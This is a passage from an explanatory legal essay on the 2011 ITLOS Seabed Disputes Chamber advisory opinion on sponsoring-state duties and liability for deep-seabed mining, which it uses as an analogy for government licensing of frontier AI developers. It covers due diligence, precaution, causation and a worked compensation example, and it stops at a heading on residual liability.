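# Sponsoring-State Duties in the 2011 Seabed Advisory Opinion as a Model for Licensing Frontier AI

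## What is a sponsoring state, and what could it have to do with AI licensing?

A sponsoring state is a state that formally takes responsibility for making sure that a company exploring or mining the international seabed obeys the rules. The arrangement comes from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the treaty that sets out the rights and duties of states at sea. On 1 February 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a body of eleven judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), gave an advisory opinion on the duties and liability of sponsoring states. Under the opinion, a sponsoring state must make its best possible efforts to keep the company within the rules, and it is liable only for damage that its own failure caused.

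The same problem arises wherever a private company's dangerous activity could harm other countries. A government that licensed the companies training the most capable AI models would be in roughly the position of a sponsoring state. The comparison is imperfect because no state owns the international seabed, and a company needs international approval to work there. AI developers build their models on national territory and need, at most, their own government's permission.

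### The Area and the Authority

UNCLOS calls the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction "the Area". It makes up 54 per cent of the ocean floor, according to Carvalho's statement to the treaty's 172 parties, *Information Reported by the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Three kinds of mineral deposit attract interest there. Polymetallic nodules, which lie on the seabed or half-buried in it, contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. Sulphides form around hydrothermal vents, and cobalt-rich crusts build up on undersea mountains. At the end of March 2026, 31 exploration contracts were in force, 19 of them for nodules. Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that states are still negotiating the rules for doing so.

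*Principles Governing the Area*, the section of UNCLOS that fixes the Area's legal status, declares the Area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, and no state or company may acquire rights to its minerals except through the treaty's procedures. Those rights belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts.

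The Authority meets in Kingston, Jamaica, and every party to UNCLOS is automatically a member. All members sit in its Assembly, which sets general policy. A 36-member Council is the executive and approves applications to explore. The Council elects the members of a Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews those applications first and later monitors the work. The Authority must also protect the marine environment and see that countries fairly share the economic benefits of mining.

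### Company, Authority and state

A company that wants to explore the Area applies to the Authority for a contract, and is called a contractor once it holds one. The company must have the nationality of a state party to UNCLOS, or be under the effective control of such a state or its nationals, and that state must sponsor it. If a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals control it, both states must sponsor it. A state that explores on its own account needs no sponsor, because the treaty already binds it.

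The state sponsors by signing a certificate. Under the nodule regulations, in the amended text of the International Seabed Authority (2013), this is a short document. It names the applicant and the state, confirms nationality or control, gives the date on which the state joined UNCLOS, and contains a statement that the state sponsors the applicant. The last item matters most. The state declares that it "assumes responsibility" under three provisions of the treaty:

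- Article 139 obliges it to ensure that the company's activities conform to the seabed part of UNCLOS.
- Article 153(4) obliges it to assist the Authority in securing compliance.
- Article 4(4) of Annex III obliges it to ensure, within its own legal system, that the contractor keeps to its contract and to the treaty. The same paragraph frees the state from liability for the contractor's failures if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

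No state has to sign such a certificate, even for its own companies. The International Seabed Authority's secretariat concluded in its *Analysis of regulation 11.2 of the Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration* (2014) that a state must satisfy itself about the applicant's nationality and who controls it before signing.

The Chamber explained in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) why a mining company needs a sponsoring state even though it already has a contract with the Authority. A treaty binds only the subjects of international law that have accepted it, which in practice means states and some international organisations. A mining company is created under a country's domestic law and cannot join UNCLOS. Sponsorship therefore applies the treaty to the company through a state (paragraph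 108). The state takes on an obligation to the other parties and fulfils it by using its power over companies of its nationality and under its control.

Enforcement depends on the same link. The Chamber's decisions are enforceable in each state party's territory like judgments of that state's highest court, so a contractor that loses a case and refuses to comply will face enforcement in a national court.

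### How the case arose

In April 2008, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., sponsored by Tonga, applied to explore for nodules in reserved areas of the Pacific. As Freestone (2011) explains in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, an applicant for a contract proposes two broadly similar sites. The Authority allots one to the applicant and reserves the other for its own mining arm or for developing states.

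Both sponsoring states were very small. Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people, 21 square kilometres of land and a GDP of $34 million, and Tonga had just over 100,000 people and a GDP of $320 million. In May 2009 the two companies asked the Authority to postpone their applications.

Nauru set out the difficulty in March 2010 in *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, a paper circulated by the International Seabed Authority. Nauru had neither the money nor the technology to mine the deep sea, so it had to work with private investors. It had agreed to sponsor a company assuming it could keep its own legal risk small, chiefly through a contract with that company. The draft contract allowed Nauru to inspect and audit the work and required the company to obey the Authority's rules. But members of the Legal and Technical Commission disagreed about what the treaty required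 of a sponsor, and Nauru could no longer tell whether such a contract would protect it. It argued that a state that permits mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment, while a state that had to pay for damage to the international seabed might face "losing more than it actually has".

Nauru went on to ask many detailed questions, including what the word "ensure" required. To ensure something ordinarily means to guarantee it, but no law can guarantee that a separate company with many subcontractors will always comply. The treaty also uses three different phrases to describe the measures a state must take, and Nauru asked which phrase counted. It also asked who would pay if a state had done everything required of it but the company caused damage that its assets and insurance didn't cover.

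Nauru also acknowledged that developing states, including itself, were unlikely to have the skills to verify whether deep-sea mining would cause serious pollution. Under the draft contract, the company would hire independent officers to monitor the work on the state's behalf where the state could not.

The Council was divided over the request, debated it at three meetings, and declined to send Nauru's questions as written. On 6 May 2010, without a vote or objection, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2010) agreed instead on three more abstract questions: what duties sponsoring states have, how far they are liable when a company they sponsor breaks the rules, and what measures they must take. Twelve states filed written statements, and nine spoke at the hearings that September. The Chamber refused Greenpeace International and the World Wide Fund for Nature permission to take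 part. The two contractors later became subsidiaries of a mining firm, The Metals Company, and are now suing the Authority in the Chamber's first contentious cases, described in EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

### The answers and their legal weight

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011) gives the Chamber's replies in full. A sponsoring state must use due diligence to make the contractor comply, which means it must make its best possible efforts but need not guarantee success. It must also meet direct obligations itself, such as assisting the Authority and taking precautions against uncertain risks. Both kinds of duty apply equally to rich and poor states unless a provision specifically makes an exception. A state is liable if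 it failed in its duties and damage occurred, but if the failure was one of due diligence, the claimant must show that it caused the damage. The state has no residual liability, so if it has met its duties, it does not have to cover damage that the contractor fails to pay for. The state must keep laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the contract runs. A private agreement with the contractor is not enough, which ruled out the plan Nauru had hoped to rely on.

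The advisory opinion interprets UNCLOS, which binds states, but the opinion itself does not bind them as a judgment binds the parties to a case. The interpretation carries unusual weight because the Chamber has the exclusive function of interpreting the treaty's seabed part, and because all eleven judges agreed. Freestone notes that the Tribunal had never before ruled completely unanimously in a case referred to it. A state that disregarded the opinion could still expect the Chamber to read the treaty the same way in an actual dispute.

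In July 2011 the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (2011) welcomed the Chamber's decision to respond and took note of the opinion "with appreciation", but did not adopt its conclusions as the Authority's own rules. In practice the Authority has still relied on them. Its secretariat's 2014 analysis of sponsorship quotes the Chamber repeatedly and treats the Chamber's reading as settled. In July 2026 Assembly members discussed requesting another opinion, on mining outside the UNCLOS system, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that they were far from consensus.

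### From seabed contractors to AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program, analyse and plan across many fields. Under a licensing system, such a developer would need a government licence before training or releasing a model above some level of capability. The regulator could attach conditions, such as testing the model, protecting it from theft or reporting accidents, and could suspend the licence if the company broke them. Licensing is stricter than requiring developers to publish their safety plans, because a company without a licence may not lawfully go ahead. An ordinary licence creates duties between a company and its own government, but under a sponsorship model the licensing state would also answer to other states for how well it supervised the company.

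No published proposal for governing AI appears to build on the 2011 opinion, so applying it to AI is reasoning by analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and financial standard-setting among the fields where scholars have looked for models, and finds that they mention the International Atomic Energy Agency especially often. These precedents are mainly useful for deciding what kind of international body to create. The seabed opinion deals with a narrower matter, the position of the state between an international body and a private company.

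Private companies do much of the work in both seabed mining and AI, and harm from either can cross borders. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organisation, argued that each country's AI policies would significantly affect others. AI has no counterpart to the Authority, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four possible kinds of institution, including an Advanced AI Governance Agency that would make and enforce international rules. Such an agency would probably have to work through national regulators, much as the Authority works through sponsoring states. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that governments keep the decisive say over international AI commitments, from setting the agenda to carrying them out, even where companies and civil society take part.

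The difference in territory weakens the analogy most on the question of how to persuade states to join. A mining company accepts the need for a sponsor because, under UNCLOS, only the Authority can grant it exclusive rights to explore a deposit. Even this inducement has limits, since The Metals Company now also seeks to mine under the law of the United States, which is not a party to the treaty. An AI developer can get the computers, electricity and staff it needs under national law. Governments that joined an AI treaty modelled on sponsorship would therefore have to accept international responsibility for an activity they are already free to permit.

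Many states may refuse. The 2020 proposal predicted that they would be reluctant to hand over authority in a field so close to national security, and suggested that its new organisation begin as a forum for debate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on domestic governance first, partly because controlling advanced AI is in tension with respecting every country's sovereignty. It acknowledges that prominent figures, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have called for some form of global oversight.

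Once a state has accepted the duty, though, an AI developer is often easier to supervise than a seabed miner because it works within the state's territory. Nauru had to supervise ships and machines far out in the Pacific, with little expertise of its own. A state that licenses an AI developer could often send inspectors to the company's offices and data centres, and its courts could order the work to stop.

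## What must a sponsoring state do?

A sponsoring state must be diligent in making its contractor obey the rules and must also meet its own direct obligations. To show diligence, it needs national laws and officials who enforce them.

### The duty to make the contractor comply

The Chamber started from the three provisions that underlie every sponsorship certificate: articles 139(1) and 153(4) of UNCLOS, and Annex III, article 4(4), which calls for "reasonably appropriate" measures. It read them together and treated the "responsibility to ensure" compliance in article 139 as central. Under each, the contractor must obey substantially the same rules, namely the seabed part of UNCLOS and its annexes, the Authority's regulations and the contractor's own contract (Advisory Opinion, paragraphs 101–106).

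Nauru asked what "ensure" meant. The Chamber answered that the state must use adequate means, try as hard as it can and "do the utmost" to make the contractor comply (paragraph 110), but does not have to succeed in every case. International lawyers call this an obligation of conduct rather than one of result. A contractor's violation therefore does not by itself put the state in breach, while a state that makes too little effort can be in breach before the contractor has done any damage.

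The Chamber gave several reasons for this reading. Treaties often use "ensure" where holding a state liable for every violation by a private company would be unreasonable, but treating the company's conduct as no concern of the state would be unsatisfactory. The French and Spanish texts of article 139 use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs closer to "watch over" than to "guarantee". Other international bodies had read similar duties the same way. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence meant adopting suitable rules and showing "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", for example by monitoring companies. Heidar (2025), the Tribunal's president, called the Chamber's reading of "responsibility to ensure" a crucial clarification.

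Article 139(1) does not mention sponsoring states. The Chamber applied it to them because, under UNCLOS, no company can work in the Area without a sponsoring state. That reasoning is weaker now that the United States licenses mining outside the treaty. Antsygina (2026), in *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*, considers whether the article might also bind a state that has not sponsored anyone, such as Canada if a Canadian company's American subsidiary mined under a US licence. Antsygina doubts that the drafters intended this, because the treaty gives such a state no way to control the subsidiary. Even on the broader reading, Canada would only have to take reasonable steps within its own legal system.

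### A standard that rises with risk and knowledge

The Chamber considered due diligence "a variable concept" (paragraph 117), so it did not give a fixed list of what diligence requires. Measures that were good enough when a state adopted them may become inadequate once scientists learn more about the harm or engineers find better ways to prevent it.

The standard also depends on risk. Prospecting, a preliminary search for deposits, is generally less risky than exploration, in which a contractor with exclusive rights studies a deposit and tests its equipment. Exploration is less risky than exploitation, meaning commercial mining. Nodules, sulphides and crusts may each call for a different level of care. A state that adequately supervised a contractor while it took samples would have to do more once the contractor began to mine, even if the treaty and the state's own laws had not changed.

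The Chamber did not list a state's own means among these factors. French (2011) criticises the omission in *From the Depths*, a long and mostly favourable commentary. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had written in 2001 that a state's economic level is relevant to judging its diligence but never excuses the state altogether. French finds it paradoxical that the Chamber let capability affect the duty of precaution but did not mention it under due diligence. In *Deep Seabed Mining*, Poisel reads the opinion as setting the highest standards of diligence for every sponsor, whatever its finances.

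### Which activities the duties cover

The duties apply to "activities in the Area". UNCLOS defines these as exploring for and exploiting the Area's minerals, but does not specify the limits of either activity. The Authority's regulations used wide definitions that included processing plants and transport systems. The Chamber preferred a narrower meaning from elsewhere in the treaty, because the regulations are subordinate to the treaty (paragraph 93). It set the limits as follows.

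| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Drilling, dredging, coring and excavating the seabed | Extracting metals from the minerals at a plant on land |
| Lifting minerals to the surface | Carrying minerals to land |
| Removing water and worthless material at sea, and disposing of it there | Marketing the minerals |
| Moving minerals between ships above the site, when directly connected with lifting | Prospecting, although parts of the opinion may also apply to it |
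| Building and operating installations and pipelines for this work | |

Removing water and waste is among the most environmentally hazardous parts of the operation, and a definition that left it out would have freed sponsoring states from any duty to control it (paragraph 97). A smelter on land falls outside the sponsor's duties even if it handles only nodules from the Area. The country where it stands has to regulate it under ordinary law.

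### The direct obligations

The Chamber named six direct obligations, which a sponsoring state owes regardless of what the contractor does. They still overlap with due diligence, because most require the state to ensure that the contractor follows a particular rule, and meeting them helps show that the state was diligent (paragraph 123).

The state must assist the Authority in controlling work in the Area. It does this mainly by exercising due diligence over its own contractor, so the obligation to assist adds little to what the state must already do. The obligation does make clear that the state supports the Authority, which supervises contractors under their contracts. The state contributes powers the Authority lacks, such as legislation and criminal or administrative penalties.

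A sponsoring state also has an obligation related to emergency orders, which the Authority's Council can issue to protect the marine environment. A contractor should guarantee that it has the money and technical capacity to comply promptly with these orders. If it has not given this guarantee, the Authority's Secretary-General can call on the sponsoring state. The state must then take measures to ensure that the contractor provides it, or see that the Authority gets help in carrying out the emergency measures itself (paragraph 138).

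The state must also make sure that victims of marine pollution can seek prompt and adequate compensation under its legal system (paragraphs 139–140). It has to provide court procedures and, where necessary, liability rules under which victims can sue the company, but this duty does not require the state to pay them itself.

The Authority's regulations on nodules and sulphides require sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration is not binding, but the Chamber held that the regulations made Principle 15 a binding obligation (paragraph 127).

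In paragraph 131 the Chamber held that precaution is also part of due diligence, so it binds sponsoring states even where those regulations do not apply. Due diligence requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage from its contractor's activities. This duty applies even when scientific evidence about the scope and possible harm of an activity is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would fail to apply the precautionary approach and so breach its duty of due diligence. If a similar duty applied to AI, a licensing state would have to respond to credible warning signs without waiting for proof that a model was dangerous.

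French objects that the Chamber changed the test without explaining why. Principle 15 concerns threats of serious or irreversible damage, while the Chamber's "plausible indications" test has a much lower threshold and sets no minimum level of harm. French considers whether the Chamber wanted a stricter test because the deep seabed is so sensitive, but finds this hard to reconcile with the regulations, which simply refer to Principle 15. Under the standard contract for sulphides, contractors need to apply precaution only "as far as reasonably possible".

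The Chamber did cite a 1999 order in which the Tribunal told Australia, Japan and New Zealand to act with "prudence and caution" over bluefin tuna stocks. That order supports the link between precaution and diligence, but not the lower threshold. French's complaint about the reasoning is therefore fair, but a sponsoring state would be unwise to ignore wording that all eleven judges adopted.

The Chamber also observed a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. French considers this the clearest statement any international tribunal had yet made on the question, though still a tentative one.

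The Chamber read the obligation to apply best environmental practices into older rules. The Authority's 2010 regulations on sulphides required such practices. Its 2000 regulations on nodules did not, and the standard contract attached to them mentioned only the best technology available to the contractor. The Chamber inferred that member states had come to accept the higher standard as science advanced. It treated best environmental practices as part of due diligence generally, and held that the older regulations should follow the newer ones unless there was a specific reason against it (paragraphs 136–137). The higher standard therefore applied to Nauru and Tonga, whose companies wanted to explore for nodules.

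Finally, the state must use due diligence to ensure that a contractor meets its obligation to submit an environmental impact assessment with its application. The state must also cooperate with the Authority in monitoring the effects of mining. One method is to compare an "impact reference zone", which shows those effects, with a "preservation reference zone" that contractors leave undisturbed. Article 206 of UNCLOS separately requires states to assess planned activities that may cause substantial pollution and to report the results.

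The Chamber said that customary law also requires an environmental impact assessment. It drew this requirement from *Pulp Mills*, which concerned a river between two countries, and considered that the same reasoning could apply to places beyond any state's jurisdiction (paragraph 148). Customary law does not specify what an assessment must contain, and the Chamber relied on the Authority's regulations and recommendations for those details. French thinks continued monitoring is probably a better safeguard than the preliminary assessment because the seabed is so remote.

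### Why a contract with the company is not enough

The Chamber held that a state must put these duties into effect through national laws and regulations, and also through administrative measures, because legislation may achieve little unless officials apply it (paragraph 218). It suggested that states set up a system for "active supervision" of the contractor and coordinate it with the Authority's work to avoid duplication.

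The measures must remain in force as long as the contract with the Authority and must cover obligations that continue after exploration ends. A state need not have them in place before the contractor signs, but until it does, it is not exercising due diligence and cannot claim the exemption from liability. It should also keep its measures under review so that they meet current standards (paragraph 222).

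The Chamber rejected Nauru's plan to rely on a sponsorship agreement because the treaty calls for laws and regulations, but it also gave practical reasons. An agreement between a state and a company creates no obligations that anyone else can invoke against the state (paragraph 224). It also lacks transparency, since neither the treaty nor the regulations require anyone to publish it or send it to the Authority. A state need not even have such an agreement, and the Authority receives only the certificate in which the state accepts responsibility (paragraph 225). If a state relied on an agreement alone, other countries would have no public measures against which to check whether it was meeting its obligations.

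French considers this preference for public law over private agreements sound in many other situations where states depend on companies. By the same reasoning, a confidential safety agreement between a government and an AI developer would not show other countries that the government was supervising the developer properly.

The Chamber left the content of the legislation largely to each state, because it did not think that judges should make policy choices. It suggested that a law might cover the contractor's finances and technical capacity, the conditions for issuing a sponsorship certificate, and penalties for breaking the rules. It also took note of existing German and Czech statutes. But a state's discretion has limits:

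- The state must act in good faith, and its measures must be reasonable, not arbitrary, and conducive to the benefit of mankind as a whole.
- The contractor's obligations must be enforceable.
- The state's environmental rules may be stricter than the Authority's but not weaker.
- The state may not otherwise impose conditions on the contractor that conflict with the seabed part of UNCLOS.

If a state fails to act reasonably, the Authority can challenge it before the Chamber. So although each state designs its own measures, the Chamber can judge whether they are "reasonably appropriate."

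### How workable is the standard?

A state still cannot easily know when it has done enough. French calls compliance "inherently difficult to assess and prone to subjective interpretation", but also credits the Chamber with "a reasonably clear benchmark". Both descriptions fit, depending on the case. A state plainly falls short if it has no legislation, relies on a private contract, sets weaker environmental rules than the Authority or ignores plausible signs of danger. The opinion is much less helpful when a state has passed a suitable law and employs inspectors, but perhaps too few.

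Governments soon wanted more guidance. French reports that when the Authority's Council discussed the opinion in July 2011, Mexico called for the Authority to draft model laws, and Australia, Bangladesh and Brazil were among those that agreed. Judges have not provided that guidance either, because the Chamber has never had to decide in a contested case whether a particular sponsor was diligent. Its first contentious cases, which EJIL: Talk! describes, are against the Authority.

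The test can still produce a definite answer when a state has done very little. In a legal opinion for Greenpeace, Nollkaemper (2026) asked what the Netherlands must do about companies under its control that take part in mining outside the UNCLOS system. These companies are not sponsored, but Nollkaemper applied the same standard of "reasonably appropriate" steps. The Dutch authorities appear to have no public-law means of enforcement, because the Netherlands has not passed the necessary legislation. Nollkaemper concludes that the lack of legislation may itself breach the state's duty, and that the state's main remaining option is to sue the offshore company Allseas in tort. Greenpeace campaigns against deep-sea mining, so the opinion serves one side of the dispute, but its point about missing legislation follows closely from what the Chamber held in 2011.

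The rule that national laws may not be weaker than international ones is also less demanding than it looks. Article 209(2) of UNCLOS requires national pollution laws to be "no less effective" than the international rules, but the Authority has still not adopted its regulations on exploitation. A sponsoring state can therefore measure its laws against finished regulations for exploration, but not yet for commercial mining. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, treats the article as evidence of what due diligence requires even of states outside the treaty, and accepts that the benchmark has less content than claimed, though it has some.

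Scientific uncertainty causes a more serious problem, because a state cannot easily take care to prevent harm that nobody can estimate. Macchi (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Deep Seabed Mining*, argues that deep-sea mining poses this problem. Scientists lack basic data on many sites and do not know how far clouds of sediment would spread or how they would affect marine life. In 1989 researchers simulated mining on the seabed off Peru, and decades later the site's biodiversity still had not recovered.

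Macchi finds that the rules do little to offset this ignorance. The exploration regulations define serious harm as a "significant adverse change" in the marine environment, but set no clear threshold for it. The quality of contractors' data varies widely. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews their impact statements during exploration but cannot reject inadequate ones. Macchi fears that companies will in effect decide for themselves what compliance means, and that sponsoring states will discover the flaws only after irreversible damage. Macchi therefore favours a pause on mining until the science and the regulations can guide it.

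Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) argue that international law already prohibits deep-sea mining unless science demonstrates that biodiversity can be adequately protected. In 2011, the Chamber required states to respond to plausible risks, but it did not decide how much they must know before they may sponsor mining at all.

A flexible standard like due diligence has one large advantage over a list of fixed measures. It can become stricter without an amendment that the 172 parties to UNCLOS would have to negotiate. When governments negotiated the treaty, they knew little about life on the deep seabed, and precise rules from that time would now be badly out of date. The Chamber raised the standard when it extended best environmental practices to nodules. In 2024 the full Tribunal required "stringent" due diligence in its opinion on climate change, discussed in Cheigh (2024), *Understanding Stringent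 Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. Even Macchi accepts that the Authority could use this flexibility to demand much more of contractors.

That advantage makes sponsors' obligations less predictable, since they accept a duty that judges may later make stricter. French welcomes the opinion overall but hesitates over how freely the Chamber reinterpreted regulations that were only about ten years old.

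A stricter standard cannot make up for missing knowledge. If nobody recorded the state of the seabed before mining began or defined how much harm was too much, a court would struggle afterwards to tell a careful sponsor from a careless one.

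## When must a sponsoring state pay for damage?

A sponsoring state must pay only when it has failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. If the state met its duties but the contractor cannot pay for the damage it caused, part of the loss may go uncompensated.

### How the Chamber derived the rule

Under the first sentence of UNCLOS article 139(2), a state is liable for damage caused by its failure to carry out its responsibilities under the seabed part of the treaty. The second sentence exempts a sponsoring state from liability for damage caused by its contractor's violations if the state has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. The Chamber held that the similar exemption in Annex III, article 4(4), has the same meaning (paragraph 216).

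For a failure of due diligence, a claimant therefore has to establish three things:

1. The contractor broke the treaty, the Authority's regulations or its contract, and damage followed.
2. The state did less than due diligence required.
3. The state's failure caused the damage.

The third element needed interpretation because the exemption mentions only a link between the contractor's conduct and the damage. Read literally, it might have made a negligent state pay for all the damage its contractor caused. The Chamber also required a link between the state's own failure and the damage, because a sponsoring state is responsible for its own conduct and not for the company's (paragraphs 181–182). The opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea describes damage by the contractor as "merely a trigger mechanism" for the state's liability. International law seldom treats a private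 company's acts as acts of the state. Exceptions include cases where the state has given the company governmental powers or has adopted its conduct as its own, and sponsorship does neither.

Article 139(2) makes a sponsoring state liable only if there is damage, whereas under the customary law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an obligation is responsible even if nobody suffers material harm. A state that sponsors a miner without passing any legislation therefore owes no compensation under the article if the miner does no damage. It has still broken the treaty, and customary law determines the consequences (paragraph 210).

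### Why liability is not strict

Under strict liability, a state would have to pay for damage no matter how careful it had been. According to Anton's 2015 talk, *Fathoming Liability in the Context of Deep Seabed Mining*, Mexico's ambassador argued for strict liability at the 2010 hearing because seabed mining is so hazardous. The *Written Statement of the International Union for Conservation of Nature* (2010) made a similar case, citing Canada's claim against the Soviet Union over the satellite Cosmos 954. In that claim, Canada maintained that absolute liability applies to activities with a higher degree of risk.

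IUCN also found some support in the drafting history of UNCLOS. In August 1970 the United States circulated a working paper that would have made states responsible, without exception, for damage from activities they authorised or sponsored. A limit on that liability first appeared in a 1976 negotiating text, and IUCN found nothing in the documents before the Chamber to explain the change. This history arguably hurts IUCN's case more than it helps, because the negotiators seem to have considered strict liability and moved away from it.

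The Chamber rejected strict liability because a sponsoring state is liable for damage only when it fails to exercise due diligence (para. 189). IUCN had itself acknowledged the main obstacle to strict liability, that it would leave the exemption for careful states with no effect.

### Direct obligations

The exemption does not help a state that breached a direct obligation, such as its duty to let victims of pollution seek compensation in its courts (paragraph 207). Only the first sentence of article 139(2) applies to direct obligations, and it contains no exemption. This is reasonable, because having good laws for controlling a company does not excuse a state from something it had to do itself. The claimant must still prove damage and a causal link, since the first sentence refers to "damage caused" by the state's failure. But the sentence does not require the contractor to have broken a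 rule.

Some duties, such as precaution, are both direct obligations and part of due diligence. A claimant would have good reason to present a failure of precaution as a breach of a direct obligation, because the state could not then invoke the exemption, and the claimant might not have to prove any violation by the contractor. The Chamber did not discuss this overlap when it addressed liability.

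### The difficulty of proving causation

The causal link between the state's breach and the damage "cannot be presumed and must be proven" (paragraph 182), but the Chamber did not explain how to prove it. International law has no single test of causation, and tribunals have used several, including whether the link is direct and certain enough.

Sun (2018), in *International environmental obligations and liabilities in deep seabed mining*, explains why this link is difficult to prove. A sponsoring state's connection with the damage is indirect because it only regulates the contractor, which controls the machines. A claimant would have to show how much the state's poor regulation contributed to what the contractor did. Sun concludes that this, together with the problem of measuring environmental harm, makes it "very difficult, if not impossible" to establish a sponsoring state's liability.

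Sun is probably right about a general failure to regulate. If a state has no inspectors, a claimant must prove what inspectors would have found and how the company would have responded, and the state will have few records to help. Claimants would face the same difficulty if states were liable on these terms for AI developers they license. A claim would be much easier to prove if the state had ignored a specific warning.

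### How much, and to whom

A liable state must pay the actual amount of the damage. Annex III, article 22, sets this measure for contractors and the Authority. The Chamber extended it to sponsoring states, relying on the customary duty to make full reparation for a wrongful act (paragraphs 193–195). The state's liability, like the contractor's, continues after exploration ends.

A sponsoring state's liability has no upper limit. The Chamber noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on the amount. Sponsoring states, by contrast, pay only if they are at fault, but then they pay for all the damage their fault caused. This matters a great deal to small states. In 2021 Pelenatita Kara of the Civil Society Forum of Tonga told Mongabay, an environmental news site, that the liability from any problem with deep-sea mining would "just be too much for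 us".

Reparation can mean restoring the environment, paying money or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. The choice depends on the damage and on whether restoration is technically feasible (paragraph 197). Restoration often won't be feasible on the deep seabed. Craig Smith, an oceanographer who has worked with the Authority since 1994, told Mongabay that restoring tens or hundreds of thousands of square kilometres would probably cost more than the mining itself. Sun notes that experts disagree about how to price environmental damage, so a duty of "full" compensation gives a court little practical guidance.

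UNCLOS does not specify who may claim, or for what. The Chamber thought that compensable damage would include harm to the Area and its resources as well as to the marine environment (paragraphs 179–180). It listed several possible claimants:

- the Authority, which has no express right to claim but acts on behalf of mankind
- other companies engaged in seabed mining
- other users of the sea
- coastal states
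- any state party to UNCLOS, because states owe the duty to preserve the environment of the high seas and the Area to all the others

The Chamber worded most of this cautiously, with "may" and "it may be argued". Still, the possibility that any party could sue is important because the deep seabed belongs to no state. If only injured neighbours could sue, there might be nobody able to do so when mining destroyed life on a remote part of the seabed.

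### Contractor, state and co-sponsors

The contractor and the state are each liable for their own failures. The Chamber rejected joint and several liability, under which a claimant could recover the whole sum from either (paragraph 201). A claimant with a case against the contractor therefore needs a separate case against the state to recover from it.

If a contractor has two sponsoring states, the states' liability is joint and several unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise (paragraph 192). The Chamber found one exception, which applies when a contractor has the nationality of one state but another controls it. The regulations require the controlling state to certify the contractor's financial viability, and that state is liable if it fails in this task.

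The Chamber did not say whether a diligent sponsor must pay for damage when only its co-sponsor was negligent. Its reasoning suggests not, because the Chamber based each state's liability on that state's own failure and said joint and several liability arises where different entities have contributed to the same damage.

### An example: $500 million of damage

Suppose a contractor discharges waste in breach of its contract and causes $500 million in damage, but can pay only $60 million, including its insurance. These figures are invented. The table shows who would pay under the Chamber's rules if the contractor paid first and any liable state could afford its share. In the last row, unlike the others, the contractor has broken no rule.

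| Facts | Contractor pays | State or states pay | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state was diligent | $60 million | Nothing | $440 million |
| The state was negligent, and this caused all the damage | $60 million | $440 million | Nothing |
| The state was negligent, but nobody can prove that this caused the damage | $60 million | Nothing | $440 million |
| Two sponsoring states were negligent, and both failures caused all the damage | $60 million | $440 million between them | Nothing |
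| The contractor broke no rule, and the state met all its duties | Nothing | Nothing | $500 million |

In the first case, the state might have had a suitable law and inspected the ship regularly, while the crew hid the discharges. The state would then have done what due diligence requires, so it would be exempt from liability.

In the second case, officials might have ignored inspectors who reported the discharges months earlier, when an order to stop would have prevented the damage. The state then owes the $440 million that the contractor cannot pay. The claimant might never receive it, however. Nauru's GDP at the time of its request was about a thirteenth of that sum.

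The opinion does not settle how much the state owes if its negligence caused only part of the damage. Suppose that a prompt order would have prevented $300 million of it. The claimant could argue that the contractor's $60 million should go towards the other $200 million, so that the state would owe the full $300 million and $140 million would go unpaid. The state could reply that the $60 million should reduce its own debt to $240 million, which would leave $200 million unpaid.

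In the third case, the state might have employed no inspectors, but the discharge came from a fault that no reasonable inspection would have detected. The state has broken its obligation but owes none of the $440 million, because its breach didn't cause the damage. Other states could still hold it responsible for the breach under customary law.

If two sponsors are liable, the claimant can demand the full $440 million from either. If one can raise only $40 million, the other must pay the remaining $400 million. UNCLOS does not specify how the two should divide the cost. If both sponsors had been diligent, neither would be liable, and the $440 million would remain unpaid.

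The table assumes that the contractor pays first, but the opinion does not set an order of recovery. It only bars double payment, so if the contractor has paid for all the damage, the claimant can recover nothing from the state (paragraph 202). The Chamber said that the "main liability" for wrongful acts in the contractor's operations rests with the contractor. It did not say whether a claimant must sue the contractor first, or whether a state that had paid the whole $500 million could recover $60 million from the contractor.

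Sun argues that the state should pay only what the contractor cannot. A 1988 convention on Antarctic minerals, which never came into force, contained such a rule for sponsoring states. The rule would protect a small state from having to pay first and seek repayment from the company afterwards, but it would not give claimants more money.

### The argument over residual liability

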